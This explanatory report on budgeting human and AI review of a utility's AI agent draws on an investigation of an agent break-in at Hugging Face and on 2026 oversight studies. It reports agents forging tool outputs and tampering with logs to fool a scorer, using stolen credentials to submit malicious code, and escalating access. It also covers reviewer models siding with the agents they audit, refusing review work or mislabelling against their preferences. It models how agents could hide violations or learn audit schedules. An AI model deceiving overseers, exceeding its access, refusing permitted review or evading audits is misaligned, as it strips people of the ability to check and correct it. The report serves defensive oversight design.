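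The second figure is lower because a transcript can belong to the right agent and still have a gap. Each reset returned an agent and its machine to an earlier state and erased the recent part of the agent's transcript. Both messages in the table's third row came from one agent, which later reasoned about seeing messages from itself that it didn't remember sending. Using a separate method, the investigators estimated that resets had erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

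By the standard exact formula, 99 successes in a sample of 100 are consistent with a true share of about 95% to almost 100%, and 93 successes with about 86% to 97%. Both ranges are far above the 30% in the earlier set.

The test's sample could not include messages that agents had deleted or conversations held elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised messages on the package server. The agents also exchanged files through outside services, though the investigators think this was a small part of the total.

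OpenAI also copied the board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had already gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletion in their transcripts, but those stop before that date. They think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board but do not rule it out. If the server had sent signed log heads to a witness from 8 July, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed earlier entries.

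The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions fell within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test over-represented stretches with many known times, so the method is less reliable elsewhere.

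### False entries in genuine transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls, meaning the transcript shows a command or result that differs from what happened. In one test, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were obvious, small-scale experiments. They expect the true number to be somewhat higher, because their search missed some examples, including one by the agent that founded the board. More sophisticated falsification would also be harder to find.

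At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. An earlier estimate with looser criteria was about 50%. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. The investigators saw no case where the aim was to fool a human reader, but a person who relied on an altered passage would still have been misled.

Some agents also edited or deleted logs inside their own workspace. This did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI captured those separately, outside the workspace. The agents often guessed this, and one called the local log "Not source of truth." The investigators found no sign that any agent had changed an earlier entry in the outside transcript by 13 July. They could not rule out such changes during the following week, when agents broke further into OpenAI's systems.

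Keeping the transcript outside the workspace therefore protected old entries, but new entries could still be false. The agent had tampered with a machine, and the recorder stored that machine's false replies as they arrived.

The visible steps the agents had to take to prepare each falsification could also expose it, as could their reasoning before and after, which often described it. A separate record from the receiving system would help more, as R-17's own log did with the three restarts. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

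### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was five million, the whole set came to 6.5 billion. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 160 working years to read it all. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, so one pass would take about 16 minutes.

They used an estimated $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI supplied free. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The model searched the full set 12 times, each time for a particular behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up what they found.

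The record was too long for people to read, so the investigators built tools to read it. They read selected passages themselves, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the sweeps, on joint projects, team structures and evading security checks, the investigators lacked time to read and use much of the final analysis.

The investigators caught several errors, some late. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched freely for interesting events, and many of its claims failed when the investigators checked them.

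The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode. It suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

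GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they say they might have missed it. Their counts of behaviour are therefore less certain than the message tracing, where a person can open the named transcript and confirm the match. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI.

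The utility could reduce this dependence by giving the same transcripts to models from two developers. Suppose that the first finds 60 false statements, the second finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists, after a person has confirmed them all. The second model found two-thirds of the first model's cases. If it found the same share of all cases, the total is about

60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75.

Together the models found 70, so they probably missed about five more. The estimate works only if the models miss different things. Two copies of one model would tend to overlook the same cases, which would increase the overlap in what they find and make the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any falsification too subtle for any of the models to recognise.

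Safety filters often make commercial models refuse to process attack code, including code that an investigator needs to understand. According to Elastic, such refusals led Hugging Face to rebuild its timeline with its own AI analysis agents. OpenAI's filters also blocked Wijk and colleagues until the company gave them a version without the cyber filters. Before an incident, the utility should find out which models will process its incident data.

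### Who set the terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI limited the period under review to 26 June–13 July, which left out the agents' earlier use of message boards during training and the later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

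Shortly before, METR had described the access a full investigation needs, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| Access METR called for | Access in this case |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, which OpenAI attested were unredacted; most lacked small parts |
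| Interview staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | None; how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators had put more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private version, and OpenAI let them publish 30. They paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted. One marked redaction covers how the investigators estimated the length of resets, so outsiders can't fully check the figure of 3% to 4%.

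Critics argued that these terms were too restrictive for the report to count as independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied all the data, could cut text from the report and will decide whether to invite outsiders next time. Some also objected to using one of the models that had taken part to investigate the group of cooperating agents, since the method would fail if that model were covering for the others.

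The investigators address part of this in the report. They write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this concern affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions. They also say that OpenAI was very forthcoming and that the exercise sets a strong precedent.

That reply is a reason to trust the answers they gave, but the critics' main complaint is about the questions they could not ask. The report is good evidence of what the agents did on the board between 8 and 13 July, but it contains almost no evidence about why training produced such agents or how far the agents got inside OpenAI afterwards.

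The completeness of the transcripts also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data but offered to publish without it if they could state the limits. OpenAI accepted, because assembling the full data would have taken much longer. It provided the larger set only after both sides had measured how much was missing. If it had refused, the published report would have relied on transcripts covering about 30% of the attack messages.

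The utility can settle such terms with its regulator and its model supplier before anything goes wrong. The investigators should be able to extend the date range if the evidence points to earlier or later events, and to take their own copy of the sealed log. They also need the right to publish their estimate of what is missing, even if the company declines to supply it.

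## What human review costs and how to spend it

Wijk and colleagues had an estimated $400,000 worth of AI processing to help them read 1,300 transcripts. The utility has a duty engineer with other work to do, so it must decide how many hours a week she spends checking the agent and what she reads in that time.

### A weekly budget

Suppose she needs three minutes for a routine item and 12 for an escalated one, because she also opens its sources.

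| What she reads | Calculation | Hours a week | What the utility gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 × 3 min | 500 | A human look at every item |
| The 50 escalations | 50 × 12 min | 10 | A check on only what the agent chose to show |
| The escalations and a random sample of 300 | 600 + 900 min | 25 | Also a 46% chance that the sample includes at least one of 20 hidden items |
| A random sample of 1,380 alone | 1,380 × 3 min | 69 | A 95% chance of the same |

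Reading everything would take 12 or 13 full-time engineers, so the utility would gain little from having an agent. The 25-hour-a-week option takes 1,300 hours a year, about 70% of a full-time job. At an assumed $80 an hour, it costs $2,000 a week, whereas storing a year of reports, calls and videos costs about $45 a month.

If she has less time, she can read a smaller sample. Reading 100 items takes five hours, but if she finds no errors, up to 3% of the remainder, or almost 300 items, could still be wrongly withheld. Or she could read 75 items a week and pool four weeks, which takes under four hours a week and gives the same 1% bound as a single sample of 300. That bound applies to the month's average, so the error rate in any one week could be higher.

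These hours cover only checking after the event. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats this as one of three oversight practices, alongside monitoring agents in real time and steering them. A utility that wants all three needs to budget more hours.

### How often people open the evidence

The budget also assumes that the engineer opens the evidence in front of her. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI systems and judge their accuracy. They gave no instructions about the references and recorded mouse movements. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references.

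Twelve students are too few to estimate rates precisely, and mouse activity doesn't show what someone reads. The students also had no stake in the answers. Still, they were asked to judge accuracy, and most of the time they did so without opening a source.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a larger experiment with 199 people recruited online. Each answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer and its source links already on the screen. Three of the chatbot's six answers were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

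Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some always checked and others never did. The chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. The convenience of a search button just below the answer may explain part of this, but the figure is still discouraging for anyone who relies on provenance links. People may check even less outside the study, because participants knew they were being tracked, and the researchers excluded those who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes.

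For the utility, the choice of reviewer may therefore matter as much as the design of the page. If one engineer always accepts the agent's account, a clearer summary may not change that. Rotating the work between two engineers would at least show any large difference between them.

Programmers' reviews of each other's code give better evidence about people at work. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer by using AI.

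After ten months, output per developer was approaching the target. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and the requests were larger. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If a developer who used to submit 100 pull requests now submits 200, the number without human review rises from 11 to 64.

The share of changes that the company reversed or repaired did not rise afterwards. Automated review, which grew from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, may have caught what people used to catch. Human review may also have rarely prevented such problems, or some problems may not have appeared yet. The study had a strong design for estimating output because it compared each developer's work before and after adopting AI. Its review figures show a trend at one company, so they are weaker evidence about cause.

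Public projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI in the open. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared once the analysis weighted contributors, so a few prolific people may account for it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

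Coding agents also ask users for permission before running certain commands or changing files. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of these requests. That figure comes from ordinary use, where nobody had established which requests should be refused. If 93% of the requests were harmless, careful and careless users could have the same approval rate.

### Why people skip the check

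One likely reason is that checking seldom finds anything. If 20 of the 9,950 withheld items are important, the engineer reads for about 25 hours, on average, to find one. In more than half of weeks, her sample of 300 will contain none. It seems safe to infer that this wears down her attention.

Deadlines also put pressure on reviewers. The company that He and colleagues studied set its target in merged pull requests, so looking for reasons not to merge one worked against the target. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that the volume of AI-assisted work could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Researchers have measured the heavier load and the silent approvals, and recorded what developers say about them, but they have not shown how much of the change the target caused.

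Access can be an obstacle too, partly because the utility keeps the logs away from the agent. If the engineer has to wait a day for a colleague's permission to open R-17's event log, she will probably accept "restarted once" and move on. None of these studies measured that effect, but the utility can do so by recording how long she waits between requesting a record and opening it.

A link may also reassure people who never open it. The students' high satisfaction fits this explanation, but Ouyang and Narechania did not test the same answers without references, so they can't show that the links raised trust. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which users considered chatbot errors manageable because they could check the answers. A summary with 30 links might therefore get less scrutiny than one with none. The utility could test this guess by removing the links from a few practice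 summaries and counting the errors its engineers find.

### Auditing an agent that can hide what it did

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent does not react to the checks. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, models an agent that does.

The agent in the model chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting a command history or using a part of the system with poorer logs. The provider that trains the agent commits in advance to a random choice of checks and sets the penalty. The agent understands these rules and picks the option with the highest expected payoff.

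In a simplified version, let g be the agent's gain from the violation, c the cost of hiding it, q the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit still detects the hidden violation, and S the penalty. The authorised action pays zero, and the violation pays

g − c − qdS.

The audits deter the agent if this is zero or less for every method of hiding. For every method that leaves some evidence, that requires

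q ≥ (g − c) ÷ (dS).

Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation and faces a penalty of 50 if an audit detects it. An audit always detects a violation left in plain view. The agent can cut the chance of detection to 30% at a cost of 4, or to 5% at a cost of 8.

| Chance of an audit | Payoff in plain view | Payoff with some hiding | Payoff with heavy hiding | Best choice | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
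| 10% | 5 | 4.5 | 1.75 | Plain view | 10% |
| 20% | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | Some hiding | 6% |
| 40% | −10 | 0 | 1 | Heavy hiding | 2% |

As audits become four times as frequent, the agent's chance of being caught falls from 10% to 2%. More auditing still deters some agents, because one that gains only 3 from the violation would give it up once the audit rate reached 6%. But the agents that continue have more reason to hide their violations. If the utility doubles its checks and finds fewer violations, it can't tell from the count alone whether the agent is committing fewer violations or hiding more of them.

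The utility would have to audit 80% of the time to deter the agent in the table. If the penalty were 1,000 instead of 50, auditing 4% of the time would be enough. Rare audits can therefore deter the agent if the penalty is large, but only while evidence survives and the agent can't learn of an audit in advance.

Rare audits depend above all on evidence surviving, because neither more audits nor a larger penalty can make up for its loss. Suppose an agent can erase every trace of its misconduct, and doing so reduces its payoff by 9 but still leaves it a certain gain of 1. It keeps that gain however often anyone audits it and however large the penalty is. To deter it, the provider would have to reduce what the agent gains from misconduct, make hiding harder or remove ways to hide. If an audit still has even a 1% chance of detecting the misconduct after the erasure, a penalty of 1,000 and an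 audit rate of 10% cancel the gain. When an agent deletes log entries, a witness's copy of the log heads can provide that chance of detection.

Similar arithmetic shows why the audit schedule must stay secret. If the agent can find out whether an audit is coming, at a loss of r from its payoff, it can violate the rule only when none is. Its expected payoff is then (1 − q)g − r, so deterring it requires an audit rate q of at least 1 − r/g. With a gain g of 10 and a loss r of 2, that is 80%, and increasing the penalty doesn't lower it. Rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to an agent that finds out the schedule.

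Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the Hugging Face break-in. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, but the agents expected disqualification at worst, so they could lose only the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and stopping earned nothing, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than giving up. The scorer was also fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to study it.

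Unlike the provider in the model, the utility doesn't write the training objective and can't multiply the penalty by 20. It can replace the agent, and it can improve the evidence. If independent records kept the chance of detection at 90% or more whatever the agent did, hiding would no longer benefit the agent overall, and the required audit rate in the example would fall from 80% to 20%. The utility can also review every command that changes a setting, because there are few and the gateway logs them all.

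The company can also reduce what the agent gains by hiding a mistake. Under the present policy, the company may replace an agent that admits its setting change caused outages. It could instead promise to replace an agent only for concealing an error, and not for one it reports promptly. This resembles the credit for stopping that Gans and Holden suggest. But they warn that leniency after a breach can weaken deterrence, so the promise should cover honest mistakes and not deliberate breaches.

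Real language models may not calculate like this. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that models adapted to audit rules much less when they did not see a table of rewards. An agent that has never seen the utility's audit schedule may not respond to it at all. The audits would still find errors, but the utility shouldn't count on them to prevent any.

### Protecting the hours and using them well

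The 25 hours need a fixed place in the rota and a second person to take the engineer's calls. Otherwise the review will be skipped in the first storm, when the agent has the most fault reports to sort. If a review doesn't happen, the summary should carry the label "unreviewed" when it goes to her manager. Adding the label takes no effort and makes a run of missed weeks obvious.

Choosing items that the agent can't predict also takes almost no extra effort. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* includes a simulated agent that reports how strongly each of several factors influenced an answer, and chooses its report to get the best possible score. When a factor's chance of being checked depended on its reported importance, the agent reported zero influence for 36.9% of the factors. When checks did not depend on the report, it reported everything truthfully. Under a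 mixed rule, with at least 10% of the checking independent of the report, about 98% of its reporting was truthful.

If the engineer checks only the claims in the summary, the agent can avoid a check by leaving something out. The simulation suggests that even a small share of independent checks could remove most of that advantage, though the simulated agent calculated perfectly. So she should keep the random sample when time is short, even if she has to cut it to 30 items.

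The utility can also display the supporting passage beside each claim. Ouyang and Narechania found that people hovered more than they clicked, so a preview probably gets more use than a link, and a passage that is already visible might get more still. Building the page might take a programmer two weeks. The engineer still has to open the full document to check claims about causes and trends.

The viewer can also log which evidence she opens. If nobody has opened a source for a month, the manager knows that reviewers read only the summary. Staff may reasonably dislike such a log, and a target of 30 opened links would encourage them to click without reading. The log can show that a document was on the screen, but it can't show whether anyone understood it. The utility will learn more by using the log to find records that are slow or awkward to use than by using it to rank engineers.

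### Planted errors

To learn how much the engineer misses, the utility has to give her some errors whose number it knows. Suppose a colleague adds 20 to the material she reads, and she catches 12. She has missed eight, or 40%. If she also finds six real errors, the best estimate of the real total in that material is

6 ÷ 0.6 = 10,

so about four real errors are still there. If all six came from her random sample of 300, the 9,950 withheld items would contain roughly 330.

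Her miss rate also changes what the sample can find. The chance that it includes at least one of 20 hidden items is 46%, but the chance that she also recognises one is

1 − (1 − 0.6 × 300/9,950)²⁰ ≈ 31%.

If she finds nothing, the upper bound on wrongly withheld items rises from about 100 to about 165.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. By the standard exact formula, catching 12 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real errors between about seven and 17. After five weeks with the same result, the total is 60 out of 100, and the range for the catch rate narrows to about 50% to 70%.

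The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the colleague plants a fire coded as "routine", the engineer will catch it, and her score will overstate how well she finds real errors. Old faults that clearly deserved escalation make good planted items once their dates and equipment numbers are changed. The colleague should also include a group like the recloser reports, where each item looks routine and only the pattern reveals the problem. Even then the result may be optimistic, because 20 planted items in a sample of 300 make errors far more common than usual, and an engineer who expects to find something probably reads more carefully.

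The planted items must stay in the engineer's review copy, because a crew might drive out to one if it appeared in the live ticket system. The viewer must show them as verified, because a failed hash check would reveal that they were planted. Before the engineer starts, the colleague enters a salted hash of the list of planted items in the log, so that nobody can later claim that a real error she missed was planted.

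At 15 minutes each, 20 planted errors take the colleague five hours to write, and the engineer needs another hour to read them. That is a lot of time for a weekly exercise. But most weeks she would otherwise find nothing, so the successes she gets from catching planted errors may have some value too.

### Handing the review to another AI

A second AI could read all 10,000 items every week, and some companies already rely on automated review. According to *Level Up!*, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

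*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested five models as reviewers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on agent transcripts in which human reviewers at METR had labelled misbehaviour. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, where an agent cheats on a task to get a better score, and about 80% of sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do. Catching more cases meant accepting more false alarms. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs.

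At those rates, a reviewer that catches 80% of important items would flag 16 of the 20 among the utility's 9,950 withheld items, plus about 497 harmless ones. The engineer would need almost 26 hours to read all 513, which is more than her whole time budget. But one flagged item in 32 is important, compared with about one in 500 in a random sample, so she would find about 15 times as many important items per hour by reading flagged items.

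*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) uses a theoretical model to reach a similar conclusion about regulators. When people have little time and must review every violation an AI flags, false alarms matter as much as the number of violations the AI detects. Partial investment in AI monitoring can create a backlog instead of deterrence. An AI reviewer that ranks items is therefore more useful to the utility than one that only flags them, because the person checking them can start at the top and stop when she runs out of time.

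Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but unsuitable where someone has to catch nearly every case. The transcripts came from test tasks, and the models that sandbagged had usually been instructed to, so the rates may not apply to fault reports. Workplace evidence is also mixed. In the survey behind *Level Up!*, developers said AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up.

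In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted additional AI sources gave more accurate answers, but people who ran ordinary web searches did not. This somewhat supports getting a second AI opinion. However, the participants chose their own sources, so those who asked a second AI may already have been better at the task.

A second opinion is worth less if it shares the first one's weaknesses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes an agent that checks a company's purchases. In one version, the agent attests to its own findings. In another, the company's internal auditors use a second agent from the same model family, and that agent reads logs that an operator could rewrite. The proposed grading scheme gives both versions the lowest grade, even though the second version adds another agent and a real audit team. This argument rests on the structure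 of the audit, not on an experiment, and Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether models favour others from the same company. The concern is more than theoretical, though, because some of the judges that Lynch and colleagues tested mislabelled transcripts when the consequence of the correct label conflicted with their preferences.

The utility should therefore choose an AI reviewer from a different developer and give it the original fault reports from the witnessed log, without the first agent's codes or reasoning. The two agents should not be able to exchange messages. A named engineer still signs the result, as the proposed audit protocol also requires. The reviewer can take the same test of 20 planted errors as the engineer, for a few cents' worth of tokens.

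One way to divide the 25 hours is then:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| 50 escalations | 10 |
| Records about the agent's own actions, and items it left unexplained | 3 |
| Claims in the summary | 1 |
| The 100 items that the AI reviewer ranks highest | 5 |
| A random sample of 100 | 5 |
| 20 planted errors, mixed in with the two groups above | 1 |

If a storm takes five of those hours, the engineer should drop the items that the AI reviewer ranked and keep the random sample. She would find more problems in the ranked items, but only the random sample can reveal a kind of problem that both AIs overlook.
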